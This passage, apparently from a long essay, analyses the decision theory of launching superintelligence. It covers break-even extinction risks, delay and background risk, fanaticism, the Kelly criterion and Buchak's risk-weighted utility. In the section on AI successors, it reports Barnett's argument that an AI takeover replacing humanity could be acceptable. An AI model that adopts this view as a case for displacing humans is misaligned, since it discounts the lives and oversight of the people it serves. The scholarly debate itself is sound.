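The AI researcher Matthew Barnett welcomed Bostrom's paper and would give even more weight to people alive now. He argues that a pause would gravely harm billions of them by delaying cures, much as stopping a surgeon at gunpoint would harm the patient. He also thinks that counting every potential future person makes the interests of living people almost irrelevant. An opponent replied that disease kills these patients, and that failing to prevent a death is different from causing one. Barnett accepts that his case for speed depends largely on the risk being low, so he and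 Bostrom's critics disagree partly about how high the risk is. His objection to counting potential people would remain even if the risk were higher.

### Reading the paper as policy

Bostrom writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Haggstrom calls Bostrom's restriction to existing people a kind of deniability clause that lets him publish reckless conclusions and then disown them as the output of one moral view. Haggstrom also objects that Bostrom never mentions consent, and says the thought of policymakers reading the paper gives him nightmares. He especially worries that it will encourage Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, to press ahead.

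Bostrom concedes that people may quote him carelessly, but he defends the method. He says ethics may be so complicated that we need to study one element at a time, and that the person-affecting view could be part of a more plausible whole. He had earlier written several papers from the impersonal view, which also counts people who may never exist, and he sees no reason to object more to one exercise than to the other.

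A philosopher can reasonably work out what a moral view implies, but Bostrom doesn't always state his conclusions as conditional on that view. He calls surgery "the appropriate analogy" for developing superintelligence without mentioning in that sentence that the comparison leaves out future generations. Unlike a patient's death in surgery, a failed launch might leave no one else alive. The analogy also obscures how much caution follows from his own models. A policymaker who remembers only the dying patient and the 97% would not guess that the optimal delay in his simplest timing model is nine years when the risk is 50% and falling by 10% a year.

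## Future generations and gains without limit

In Bostrom's timing models, the deadline is the death of people alive now. That deadline matters much less on the impersonal view, because humanity can continue after they die. If people decline the gamble today, their descendants may still reach the same good future by a safer route.

Suppose that a long and flourishing future is worth V, that the lives people would lead in the meantime are worth b, and that humanity has a chance s of reaching the good future later if it declines now. The baseline is then sV + b. With success worth V and doom worth zero, the break-even risk is

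p* = (V − sV − b)/V = 1 − s − b/V.

| Chance of reaching the good future later (V = 1,000) | Break-even risk at b = 1 | Break-even risk at b = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.9% | 99.95% |
| 50% | 49.9% | 49.95% |
| 90% | 9.9% | 9.95% |
| 99% | 0.9% | 0.95% |

Halving the value of present lives moves the break-even risk by 0.05 percentage points, while changing the chance of a second opportunity moves it by as much as 99 points. Two people can therefore agree completely about how good life is now and still belong in different parts of the table. Someone who shares wolajacy's fear that a pause would turn into a long AI winter belongs near the top, and someone who expects a pause to end in a safer launch belongs near the bottom.

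### The price of delay

Bostrom's 2003 argument about "astronomical waste" is the best-known case for patience. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10 trillion stars. If each could support 10 billion people, every century of delay in settling them would lose about 10^23 potential lives, or more than 10 trillion a second. If computers could run human minds, the loss would be about 10^29 lives a second.

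Bostrom argued against rushing, even though these numbers seem to favour it. Galaxies last for billions of years. If a civilisation would flourish for a billion years, each percentage point of extinction risk takes away 10 million of those years in expectation, so lowering the risk by one point is worth a delay of up to 10 million years. By the same reasoning, a one-year delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk by more than one in a billion.

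The argument doesn't require utilitarianism, only that a significant part of what matters adds up across people and counts equally whenever it occurs. Bostrom already noted then that someone who cares mainly about existing people must also consider that those people may die of old age before the gains arrive. His 2026 model is about this trade-off.

The exchange rate assumes that delay changes only the chance of survival, not how good the surviving civilisation will be. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) gives an example in which this assumption fails. A world government would cut the risk of extinction from engineered diseases from 1% to zero, but its authoritarian control would make all later civilisation 5% less valuable. The future's expected value would be 95% of its potential with the world government, compared with 99% without it. A pause in AI development that depended on similar control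 could also lower the future's expected value, even if it made extinction less likely.

### Other dangers while waiting

Waiting also exposes humanity to nuclear war, engineered diseases and other threats. Damon Binder built a simple model of this trade-off, which assumes that a successful superintelligence would protect humanity from all these threats. The background risk β (beta) is the yearly chance of extinction from causes other than the launch, and the launch risk p falls at a proportional rate r. Humanity's chance of a good future is its chance of surviving until the launch multiplied by 1 − p, its chance of surviving the launch.

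Another year of waiting lowers the first factor by a proportion β. It raises the second by rp, which is a proportional gain of rp/(1 − p). The best time to launch is when the two are equal:

rp/(1 − p) = β, or p = β/(β + r).

This threshold is nearly the same as the one in Bostrom's simplest timing model, except that it uses humanity's yearly chance of extinction instead of a person's yearly chance of dying. In the table, the launch risk is assumed to fall by 10% a year.

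| Yearly background risk | Launch once the risk is below | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 59 years |
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 38 years |
| 1% | 9% | 17 years |
| 2.5% (a person's death rate in Bostrom's model) | 19% | 9 years |

With a background risk of 0.1%, waiting 38 years raises the chance of a good future from 50% to about 95%. Much of the disagreement between the personal and impersonal views therefore comes from one number, since people die far more often than species do. (A leader who fears losing a war may also use a higher number than humanity should.)

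Binder was surprised at how easily a launch risk of a few per cent could be rational for humanity. But the model favours launching because it assumes that superintelligence would remove every other danger. If success only halved a background risk of 1% a year, the threshold would fall from 9% to about 4%. Including fates worse than extinction, which the model leaves out, would lower the threshold further.

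Stalled safety research has the opposite effect, because an impersonal planner waits only while waiting makes the launch safer. If r is zero, the planner's threshold is 100%, since a constant background risk eventually kills everyone and launching offers some chance of escape.

### If the danger never ends

The astronomical waste argument assumes that humanity could become safe enough to enjoy a vast future. The philosopher David Thorstad, in *High risk, low reward*, examines what the future is worth if it stays dangerous. In his simplest model, v stands for the value of a century of human life and r for the chance of extinction in each century. People complete the first century with probability 1 − r, the second with probability (1 − r)², and so on. Adding up the value of all these centuries gives

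v(1 − r)/r.

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only 4 centuries. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999. Thorstad chose 20% to represent the pessimists he is addressing, such as the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 at one in six. (In Binder's formula, a background risk of 20% a century would justify launching at about 2%.)

Removing this century's risk entirely would be worth one extra century, whatever the risk per century, because later centuries would be as dangerous as before. If the risk is 20% per century, lowering this century's risk by one percentage point is worth five years of human life, compared with 10 million years in Bostrom's argument.

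If future centuries are increasingly valuable, reducing risk now is worth more, but the increase is much smaller when the risk is high. Suppose the next century is worth four times as much as this one, the century after that nine times as much, and so on. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth 49,950 present centuries if the risk is 0.2% a century, but only 4.5 if it is 20%. If every century is instead worth the same, even cutting the risk in *every* century by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, is worth only five ninths of a century.

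Thorstad thinks pessimists can best defend the astronomical value of safety by claiming that humanity is in a "time of perils", a dangerous period that will soon end. If the risk stays at 20% per century for two centuries and then drops to 0.1%, the future is worth about 641 centuries. If the dangerous period lasts ten centuries, the future is worth about 111. Thorstad doubts that the evidence supports such a drop.

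Superintelligence might cause it, so the model applies to the gamble. Suppose first that success doubles the value of each century but leaves the risk at 20%. The future is then worth 8 centuries after success and 4 without it, so the break-even risk is 50%. Halving the value of life without AI raises this to 75%, as in the simplest version of the gamble. Present welfare again affects the break-even risk because success does not bring a future vast enough to outweigh it.

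If success cuts the risk to 0.1% a century without improving life, it is worth 999 centuries. The break-even risk is then 99.6%, provided nothing else could end the time of perils. In Thorstad's model, pessimism about the world without AI makes safety work less valuable, but it can make a desperate launch look better. A later, safer launch is still preferable if humanity is likely to survive long enough to make it.

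### Patience and the same ceiling

A constant risk of extinction works like a discount rate because it makes each later century count for less. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) finds a similar effect in people's behaviour. In its economic model, people who care about their children can partly offset their own mortality by having children, but they cannot offset extinction this way. Awareness of extinction risk makes people more impatient, which gives them less reason to pay to prevent extinction.

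If AI brings only wealth, planners who discount the future very little refuse almost any risk of extinction in Jones's one-off gamble for infinite consumption, because they would be endangering an almost endless future just to reach the ceiling on utility sooner. For γ = 2, the highest risk they accept under Jones's formula falls to 0.7% when the effective discount rate (which also reflects births and deaths) is 0.1% a year, and it approaches zero as the rate does.

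Low discounting instead raises the cut-off if AI also halves the death rate, because mortality never falls without AI in Jones's model, so every future generation would lose the extra years. The cut-off would fall again if ordinary medicine could achieve the same gains a century or two later. As in the first table, a patient planner's decision depends mostly on whether the gains will still be available later.

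### The value of AI successors

All these arguments for patience assume that doom has zero value, which leaves out any value that AI successors might have. Barnett objects that treating their arrival as the end of everything valuable is a preference for the human species rather than a concern for welfare. He compares a takeover to the succession of generations, in which everyone running the world dies and others carry on. He says killing everyone alive would still be a terrible wrong to them, but he thinks their own interests favour speed if the risk is low, such as below 15%.

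If an AI civilisation would be worth a fraction d of a human one, and present lives are too small a part of the total to matter, the break-even risk is (1 − s)/(1 − d), where s is the chance of reaching the good future later by waiting. When s is 90%, the break-even risk is 10% at d = 0 and 20% at d = 0.5. It reaches 100% at d = 0.9, because being replaced by AI is then as good as waiting. If AI successors would create more suffering than happiness, d is negative, and at d = −0.5 the break-even risk is about 7%.

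One objection is that AI systems may not be conscious, in which case their civilisation could contain no welfare. Barnett replies that many people who want to delay AI hold functionalist theories, on which consciousness depends on how a system processes information and not on what it is made of. Another objection is that AI systems would probably not care about what humans value. Barnett answers that nobody knows whether their civilisation would be better or worse than ours, so neither should be the default assumption.

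Ignorance of this kind does not make the two civilisations equal in expected value, however. If an AI civilisation is equally likely to be as valuable as a human one or worth nothing, d is one half. A takeover that killed eight billion people would also show that the new rulers put little weight on the welfare of others. But human civilisation might also waste most of its potential. Moorhouse and MacAskill think near-best futures are rare. The less value one expects from human civilisation, the easier it is for AI successors to match it.

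### Prizes without a ceiling

Now suppose the prize is available only through the gamble, so the baseline stays fixed as the prize grows. If doom has a value of zero, the break-even risk is 1 − B/U, where B is the value of the baseline and U is the value of the prize. If utility has no upper limit, a large enough prize justifies any risk short of certainty. A 99.9999% risk of extinction is justified if the prize is worth more than a million times the baseline, and a civilisation spread over trillions of stars could easily be worth that to someone who adds up welfare.

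Bounded utility prevents this. If the baseline is worth B and no future can be worth more than some maximum M, the break-even risk can never exceed 1 − B/M. As with consumption, much then depends on how high the maximum is. If the baseline is half of M, no prize justifies a risk above 50%, and if it is a quarter of M, the limit is 75%. A maximum therefore makes the baseline matter again, but it leads to caution only if the baseline is already close to it.

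Ordinary intuition supports a limit on how good a future can be. *Beyond Existential Risk* considers a guaranteed common-sense utopia, the world of a hundred billion happy and free people described earlier. Intuitively, no future could be good enough to make a 0.1% chance of it, with a 99.9% chance of painless extinction, better than that guarantee. But this judgement requires only that the best future be worth less than a thousand common-sense utopias. If it is worth 333, someone who rejects that gamble should still accept one with a 0.4% chance of the best future and a 99.6% chance of extinction.

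### The devil's deals

Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that every way of handling such prizes has a disturbing consequence. They imagine a dying woman who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 99.9%, and she accepts. He keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the prize by ten and lowers its probability by a tenth of one per cent. After 50,000 trades, she has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than one chance in 10^21 of working, and she dies that night.

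A theory is reckless if it implies that every trade, and the whole series, is worth making. For any sure benefit and any tiny probability, some finite prize at that probability would then be better. A theory is timid if it implies that one of the trades is not worth making. At some point, no increase in the prize can then make up for a slight fall in its probability. The only other option is to accept each trade but not the series, which violates transitivity. Under expected utility theory, recklessness means that utility has no upper limit, and timidity means that it has one.

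Timidity is harder to defend than it first appears. Suppose a machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 lives. Engineers modify it so that, if it works, it will almost always save 10,000, but one time in a hundred it will save only 999. That seems a clear improvement. Now suppose they make a thousand such changes in total, each multiplying the lives saved in the good case by ten and subtracting one in the bad case. The final machine has a 9.9% chance of saving an astronomical number of people and otherwise saves no one. A timid theory can imply that this machine is no better than the original, so it must deny that at least one of the changes was an improvement.

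Timid theories also make choices depend on distant events that nobody can affect. If the total value in the universe has a ceiling, and remote galaxies have long been full of wonderful lives, then rescuing hundreds of millions of people from extreme poverty might add almost no value. Beckstead and Thomas find this implausible. Their objection also applies to the AI gamble, since how much humanity's survival matters could depend on what happened in other galaxies.

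Ignoring very unlikely outcomes is another way to be timid. But any outcome is very unlikely if described in enough detail, so a crude version of this rule would ignore every outcome. Beckstead and Thomas construct a better version, which largely disregards the very best and worst outcomes, but argue that it still leads to an especially implausible form of timidity.

Recklessness has its own problems. Under a reckless theory, any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, is better than any guaranteed finite benefit. Someone who is unsure which theory of value is correct, and who averages across the theories by expected utility, must also act recklessly if they give the reckless theory any credence at all.

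### The case for fanaticism

Philosophers often call recklessness fanaticism. The most direct defence is Wilkinson's *In defense of fanaticism* (2020), which begins with a choice about how to spend $2,000. The money could go to a charity that would certainly save a person from malaria, or to one that funds speculative physics with a minuscule chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Wilkinson admits that choosing the physics seems wrong, but argues that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse.

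He first questions the intuition, because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a one-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a one-in-a-million chance. He then gives several arguments that do not assume expected utility theory, including one with the same structure as the devil's deals. Another starts from the principle that multiplying all the values at stake by the same amount should not change which gamble is better. A person who rejects fanaticism must either give up this principle or accept that an imperceptible change in probability can outweigh an astronomical change in value.

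Wilkinson's strongest argument concerns ancient Egypt. Anyone who judges actions by the total value in the universe is uncertain how much value the past contained. With the right pattern of uncertainty about the Egyptians' lives, a long shot at a huge benefit becomes at least as likely as the safe option to produce a total above any given level, and more likely for some levels. The long shot is then better by a principle that almost everyone accepts. An opponent of fanaticism therefore has to prefer the long shot while unsure about Egypt but not once the facts are known, so archaeological findings could determine which charity to support. In some cases, they would know in advance that their ranking of the options would change whatever the archaeologists found.

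These arguments are still disputed. Wilkinson's *Egyptology and Fanaticism* defends the Egyptian argument against Jeffrey Russell and Zachary Goodsell. Russell had shown that similar general principles, about ignoring distant events and anticipating new information, can also count against fanaticism. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* concedes that people have biases about small probabilities but still treats the physics example as an apparent counterexample to expected value theory. *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) goes further and recommends abandoning the formal theory when it gives absurd results for huge values.

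The last suggestion is reasonable for the devil's final ticket but helps little with AI. Rejecting fanaticism rules out accepting near-certain doom for an unlimited prize, which almost nobody in the AI debate proposes. A person can reject fanaticism and still accept a 10% risk of extinction, because a 90% chance of success is high. Someone who thinks the risk is 50% has to decide whether success would be twice as good as the baseline, a question that doesn't involve tiny probabilities.

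If success would be infinitely good, ordinary expected value can't distinguish a 10% chance of success from a 90% chance, since a tenth of infinity is still infinite. The same problem arises in the St Petersburg gamble, which pays 2 if a coin first lands heads on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds 1 to the expected value, so the total is infinite. *Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) addresses this by giving such gambles infinite values of different sizes, so that a smaller probability of playing one is worth proportionally less. The method gives up the continuity axiom, but under it a safer AI launch next decade would be better than a dangerous one today, even if success would be infinitely good.

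### Betting everything, again and again

Repeated bets can lead to near-certain ruin even when the prizes are finite and the probabilities aren't tiny. Suppose a bet doubles the value of the world with probability 51% and destroys it otherwise. One round multiplies the expected value by 0.51 × 2 = 1.02, so someone whose utility is proportional to value should accept, and should accept each later round for the same reason. After ten rounds, the expected value is 1.02^10, or about 1.22, times the original, but the chance that anything survives is 0.51^10, or about 1 in 840. All of the expected value comes from that case, in which the world is 1,024 times as valuable.

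Defenders of expected value often say that its risks average out over many bets. The risks do average out if the bets are independent and a loser can keep betting. Bradley Monton, a critic of fanaticism, objects that one person's life is too short for long shots to average out. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral choices, so a policy of maximising expected value can benefit the group. The possibility of extinction undermines this reply, because one loss would end everyone's bets.

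Professional gamblers have a rule for avoiding ruin, named after the physicist John Kelly. It recommends staking the fraction f of one's money that maximises the average logarithm of wealth. For an even-money bet won with probability p, that average changes by

p log(1 + f) + (1 − p) log(1 − f),

which is highest when f = 2p − 1. With a 51% chance of winning, a Kelly bettor stakes 2% of their money each time. Their average wealth after ten rounds is only 0.4% higher than at the start, but they can't go bankrupt. Over enough rounds, a Kelly bettor almost certainly ends up richer than someone who stakes any other fixed fraction.

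The blogger Scott Alexander applied the Kelly criterion, a rule for sizing bets, to AI. He agreed with enthusiasts that technology has been a great bet overall and that excessive fear of nuclear power did a lot of harm. But he argued that most technologies fail in limited ways, so society can lose some of these bets and still prosper from the rest. Developing a technology that could destroy the world stakes everything, which the Kelly criterion rules out however good the odds.

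The comparison is a good reason to be wary of a policy of repeatedly accepting extinction gambles. Ten launches with a 10% risk each would leave humanity only a 35% chance of surviving. But the rule does not carry over directly to a single launch. The Kelly rule is for choosing how much to stake, and someone deciding whether to launch a superintelligence that could kill everyone can't stake only a fraction of humanity. When the only options are to stake everything or nothing, the rule rules out even a one-in-a-trillion risk of ruin, however large the prize, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity. This total refusal conflicts with the continuity axiom.

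The rule's main justification, faster growth in the long run, also applies only if there are many bets. If a launch would settle humanity's fate for good, a cautious bettor would have no later rounds in which to overtake a bold one. If there would be later opportunities, their value should be counted in the baseline, where it already weighs against launching now.

*Kelly Criterion is for Cowards* argues that going all in is right even in a repeated game, as long as the player is certain of a huge edge, and that the intuition against it is mistaken. The post accepts that more realistic conditions, such as uncertainty about the odds, bring back some ordinary caution. If the 51% bet really has a 49% chance of winning, ten rounds of staking everything reduce the average result to 0.82 times the original stake, and the gambler won't find out from experience because the first loss ends the game.

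Some of Alexander's readers replied that AI development is a series of bets rather than a single one, and that the Kelly criterion would favor starting small and staking more as results arrive. This argument fits chatbots and image generators well, since their failures leave most of the world intact. It stops applying once a system is capable enough to kill everyone, because even a limited trial then puts everyone's life at risk.

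## Risk aversion beyond diminishing returns

The Kelly rule leads to cautious bets because the logarithm of wealth has diminishing returns. In expected utility theory, diminishing returns are the only source of caution. But someone can value every dollar equally and still hate the thought of ending up with nothing.

In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, the philosopher Lara Buchak imagines two people who would both rather have $50 than toss a coin for $100 or nothing. Alice needs exactly $50 for a bus ticket and has little use for more. Bob would enjoy the second $50 as much as the first, but he would rather be sure of getting something. An economist who saw only this choice would have to give both a utility function with diminishing returns. That fits Alice but not Bob, at least if utility is supposed to measure how much he wants the money.

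Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán (2024), in *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems*, compare two coin tosses with payoffs in units of utility. The first yields 10 on heads and −1 on tails. The second yields 1,000,010 on heads and −1,000,001 on tails. Both have an expected utility of 4.5, so expected utility theory ranks them equally, but nearly everyone would see a difference between them. Because the payoffs are already in utility, diminishing returns can't explain a preference for the smaller bet.

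### What small bets reveal

Suppose a woman would refuse a 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $110, however rich or poor she was. Many people would do the same. *Diminishing Marginal Utility of Wealth Cannot Explain Risk Aversion* (Rabin 2000) shows that if diminishing returns are her reason, she must also refuse any 50–50 bet that could lose her $1,000, however much she could win.

The proof depends on how fast the value of a dollar has to fall. Because she refuses the bet, the next $110 must be worth no more to her than the last $100, so the average dollar gained is worth at most 10/11 of the average dollar lost. The midpoint of the gain is $105 above the midpoint of the loss, and she would refuse at any level of wealth, so the value of a dollar must keep falling by about 9% for every $105 of added wealth. If it falls steadily, all the money she could ever gain is worth only about $1,100 to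 her, counting each dollar at the value she places on a dollar now. On the same measure, the $1,000 she could lose is worth about $1,600, because she values those dollars more than the next one she would gain.

Hardly anyone has such preferences about large bets, so Rabin concludes that diminishing returns are not the reason people refuse small ones. He argues that people refuse them because they judge gains and losses against what they have now, and mind the losses more. The result also holds under a weaker assumption. If diminishing returns were the reason, someone who refuses to risk $100 for $105 whenever their wealth is below $350,000 would also have to refuse to risk $4,000 for $635,670 when their wealth is $340,000.

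Caution about small sums is therefore poor evidence about bets that put civilisation at risk. With CRRA utility, a person who consumes $40,000 a year and refuses the $110 bet must have a γ of about 36. They would turn down infinite wealth at any extinction risk above 0.5% if their consumption would otherwise stay at its present level. With a γ of 2, the threshold would be 14%. Rabin accepts that diminishing returns probably explain much of people's dislike of large financial risks. His theorem does not determine how high γ should be for an AI launch, but the evidence has to come from choices with large stakes.

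Some caution about small bets is a mistake that comes from judging each bet alone. Many people would refuse a single 50–50 bet to lose $100 or gain $200, but a hundred such bets together have only a 1 in 2,300 chance of a net loss. Wariness of a single extinction gamble is not the same mistake, because nobody could keep betting after a loss.

### Giving extra weight to bad outcomes

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais devised the best-known challenge to expected utility theory. In *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, Mogensen (2024) presents it as a lottery with 100 numbered tickets, one of which wins.

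| Gamble | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1 million | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| D | $0 | $1 million | $1 million |

People tend to prefer B to A, but C to D. No utility function allows both preferences. If $0 has a utility of zero, preferring B to A means that an 11% chance of $1 million is worth more than a 10% chance of $5 million. Preferring C to D means the opposite. The independence axiom rules out this pattern because the two choices differ only in what tickets 1–89 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever gamble the person picks.

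Buchak thinks the pattern can be rational, because the payout on the first 89 tickets affects what a person gets by playing safe. Choosing B guarantees $1 million, while choosing D only raises the chance of a prize from 10% to 11%. Someone can reasonably give up a chance at $5 million for a guarantee but refuse to give it up for one percentage point. More generally, Buchak argues that people pursuing their goals have to decide how much they want each outcome, how likely each one is, and how far to trade security for the chance of something better. Expected utility theory requires everyone to settle the last question by going by the average, and she sees no reason why they must.

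Her alternative is risk-weighted expected utility. It starts with the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, weighted by a function r of the chance of getting it. For the AI gamble, with doom as the worst outcome, this gives

D + r(1 − p)(U − D).

The function r rises from 0 to 1 as the probability does. If r(x) = x, the formula is ordinary expected utility. If r(x) = x², a 50% chance of improvement gets a weight of only 25%. The gamble and the baseline are equally good when

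r(1 − p*) = (B − D)/(U − D).

With r(x) = x² and doom valued at zero, (1 − p*)² = B/U, so the break-even risk is 1 − √(B/U). This risk aversion lowers the break-even risk from 50% to 29% if the baseline is half as good as success, and from 97% to 83% if the baseline is 1/35 as good, as in Bostrom's comparison of 40 years with 1,400.

According to Mogensen, Buchak also thinks a person can reasonably care five times as much about the worse half of the possible outcomes as about the better half, but not much more. A ratio of five makes r(½) equal to one sixth, roughly the value given by r(x) = x^2.58.

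| Baseline as a share of success (D = 0) | Expected utility | r(x) = x² | r(x) = x^2.58 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9/10 | 10% | 5% | 4% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 29% | 24% |
| 1/35 | 97% | 83% | 75% |
| 1/1,000 | 99.9% | 96.8% | 93.1% |

Risk weighting makes it easier to justify refusing odds like Hubinger's. Without it, someone who refuses a 10% risk can think success would improve on the baseline by at most 11%. That maximum rises to 23% with r(x) = x², or 31% near Buchak's limit. Even 31% is a small improvement for a future like the one in Kruger's vote. Risk weighting also makes the view of present life matter more. If success is worth a hundred times the baseline, halving the baseline raises the break-even risk by three percentage points with r(x) = x², compared with half a point without risk weighting. But a big enough prize still justifies any risk short of certainty, so risk weighting alone does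 not prevent fanaticism.

Risk weighting also explains Rabin's small bet more sensibly. If the woman values every dollar equally and refuses because of risk weighting, r(½) must be below 100/210, or 0.476. The mild function r(x) = x^1.07 achieves that, and it lowers the break-even risk for a doubling of welfare only from 50% to 48%. This inference assumes she weighs risks to humanity as she weighs risks to her money. Buchak has tentatively assumed that each person has one risk function for everything, but people might well be more cautious about extinction than about losing $100.

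### The refusal of any risk

Even under the most cautious function in the table, some extinction risks are small enough to accept. Yet some people seem to refuse any risk of death, however small. *Risk aversion and Catastrophic risks* (Blasco and Chichilnisky 2018) discusses an experiment in which people imagined being offered $220,000 to swallow one of a billion identical pills, exactly one of which was deadly. In 1998 about half refused, and some said they would refuse whatever the odds. As long as r is continuous, r(1 − p) approaches 1 as p shrinks to 0, so Buchak's theory cannot explain people who say they would refuse at any odds.

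Chichilnisky's solution gives the worst possible outcome a fixed weight that doesn't shrink with its probability. If doom is worth zero and success is twice as good as the baseline, a fixed weight above 50% leads a person to refuse any launch that could kill everyone. But the background risk of extinction remains if people decline, so the fixed weight applies to both options and cancels out. The person then compares ordinary expected utilities and no longer refuses every launch that carries this risk.

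### Changing plans and changing descriptions

The most serious objection to theories like Buchak's concerns choices made in stages. Peter Hammond proved in 1988 that people who don't maximise expected utility will either be inconsistent over time or care about something besides consequences (Buchak, *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2022).

Suppose a company is building a system that has a 90% chance of never working, which would leave the world at the baseline. If the system works, launching it carries a 20% risk of extinction. Let a successful launch be worth 2, the baseline 1 and extinction 0. A minister with r(x) = x² must decide today whether to permit a launch if the system works.

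With three outcomes, the formula adds each step up from the worst outcome, weighted by r of the chance of getting at least that far. Permitting the launch gives a 98% chance of at least the baseline and an 8% chance of success, so it is worth

0.98² × 1 + 0.08² × 1 = 0.967.

That is less than 1, so the minister bans it. If the system turns out to work, launching is worth 0.8² × 2 = 1.28, so the minister wants to lift the ban. Today they would sacrifice up to 3% of the baseline's value for a ban that they would then want to repeal. Their break-even risk is under 5% before they know whether the system works and 29% once they know it does. A minister who maximised expected utility would break even at 50% both times.

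According to Buchak's encyclopedia entry, defenders of a rival theory can reply either that the theory avoids the problem or that people who have the problem are not irrational. The minister could keep the ban because it was part of the best plan, or predict wanting to lift it later and make it hard to repeal. These are reasonable ways for one person to manage their future choices, but they work less well for a government, whose successors may not feel bound by the plan, or for an AI company under commercial pressure. Such a company could sincerely promise a strict risk limit years in advance and then, without changing its attitude to risk, prefer to break it.

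Another objection is that the answer depends on how finely someone describes the outcomes. Suppose success might be worth either 1 or 3, with equal chances, instead of exactly 2. Its expected utility is unchanged, but with r(x) = x² the break-even risk falls from 29% to 18%. If the baseline is proportionally as uncertain, and might be worth 0.5 or 1.5, the break-even risk returns to 29%. In principle, a person should describe both options as fully as possible, including everything that matters to them, but nobody can write out every way the next thousand years might go. Someone who applies risk weighting to an AI launch should at least describe the world without the launch in as much detail as the world with it.

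Defenders of expected utility can also use redescription. Mogensen credits Howard Raiffa with suggesting that Allais's choices make sense once the outcomes include regret, since winning nothing after turning down a sure million feels worse than winning nothing when it was always likely. Richard Pettigrew takes up this strategy in *Buchak on risk and rationality III* (2014). He also worries that people who violate expected utility theory don't rank their options by their own estimates of the options' value. Buchak would answer that averaging is only one way to judge a means to an end. She also thinks redescription misses Bob's reason, which is about the spread of the whole gamble. Regret is an especially poor explanation of caution about extinction, because nobody would be left to feel it.

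*Rational risk-aversion* (Bottomley and Williamson, 2023) argues that no existing theory, including Buchak's, handles risk adequately. But for a single launch with known odds, its objections don't change the 29% limit for someone who gives bad outcomes more weight than their probabilities warrant.

### When extinction is not the worst outcome

In the cases so far, doom has been the worst possible outcome, so giving extra weight to the worst outcome has favoured declining the risk. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, shows how the same attitude can favour extinction. He imagines a donor who can support a fund that makes a long happy future more likely, support a charity that works towards a painless end to humanity, or do nothing. The donor wants as much human happiness as possible, and one unit of utility is a year of extraordinarily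 happy life.

The table gives Pettigrew's utilities and his probabilities if the donor does nothing. The last column shows the weight each future receives when r(x) = x^1.5.

| Future | Utility | Probability | Risk-adjusted weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A billion years of happiness for 10 billion people | 10^19 | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 32 million |
| A long mediocre future or a shorter happy one | 10^11 | 99% | 98.5% |
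| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| A billion years of misery for 10 billion people | −10^19 | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 6.7 million |

The long happy future is a hundred times as likely as the miserable one, but the miserable one gets nearly five times as much weight. Easwaran (2026), in *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility*, explains that an outcome's weight depends on both its own probability and the chance of getting something better. The miserable future's weight rises by half because it ranks last, while the happy future's weight falls by a factor of more than 300 because it ranks first.

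Suppose a donation to the fund lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other futures become more likely in proportion. Expected utility then rises by about a billion happy years. But some of the probability taken from extinction goes to the miserable future, and for a donor with r(x) = x^1.5, that harm outweighs the benefit of the rest. This donor ranks the charity for a quiet end above doing nothing, and doing nothing above the fund. The donor need not be unusually risk-averse to reach this ranking. With this function, a coin toss for 100 units or nothing is worth the same as about 35 units for certain, which is well within Buchak's limit.

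Pettigrew extends the conclusion to donors who don't mind risk. He compares them to the leader of a roped group, who should turn back if three of the eight climbers would refuse the danger, even if the other five would go on. He argues that most people are averse to risk, so someone choosing for all of humanity should be too. He does not recommend hastening extinction. He is unsure what to conclude and hopes the argument will make people think harder about risk in moral decisions.

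At moderate levels of caution, the argument's conclusion depends heavily on its numbers. Pettigrew calculates that with r(x) = x^1.5 the donor should prefer the fund after all if art, knowledge and other achievements make the happy future more than 2.5 times as good, without making the miserable one worse. With r(x) = x^1.6, even making it eight times as good is not enough. A donor with r(x) = x^1.5 would also support the fund if the probability of a billion miserable years were one in 100 million instead of one in 10 million, and nobody can estimate that probability to within a factor of ten.

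Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, give a better reason to reject the conclusion, one that holds at any level of caution. Someone who fears a miserable future can work to prevent it directly, for example by opposing permanent totalitarianism or factory farming. It is better to replace a given chance of misery with a chance of a decent future than with a chance of extinction. They add that hardly anyone would stop having children voluntarily, so an attempt to end humanity would probably be violent and might make a miserable future more likely.

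They also dispute the climbing example. They suggest that the leader should turn back because going on would expose people to serious harm without their consent, and that this reason doesn't depend on giving cautious attitudes special respect. Mogensen has a different objection. To respect people's attitudes to risk, a decision-maker should work out how good the gamble is for each person, using that person's own attitude, and then combine the results. But a gamble has no definite value for someone who exists in only some of its outcomes, so this method fails for almost everyone in the long-run future.

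These replies defeat the case for a quiet end, but not the more general point that risk aversion can favor or oppose a gamble, depending on which outcome is worst and which choice could lead to it. Knutsson (2025), in *Ethical analysis of purported risks and disasters*, notes that measures against one kind of disaster can increase the risk of another. Three versions of the AI gamble, each with success valued at 2 and extinction at 0, show how much these two factors matter.

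| What could lead to a miserable future | Expected utility | r(x) = x² |
|---|---|---|
| Neither choice | 50% | 29% |
| A failed launch | 33% | 18% |
| Declining to launch | 50% | 84% |

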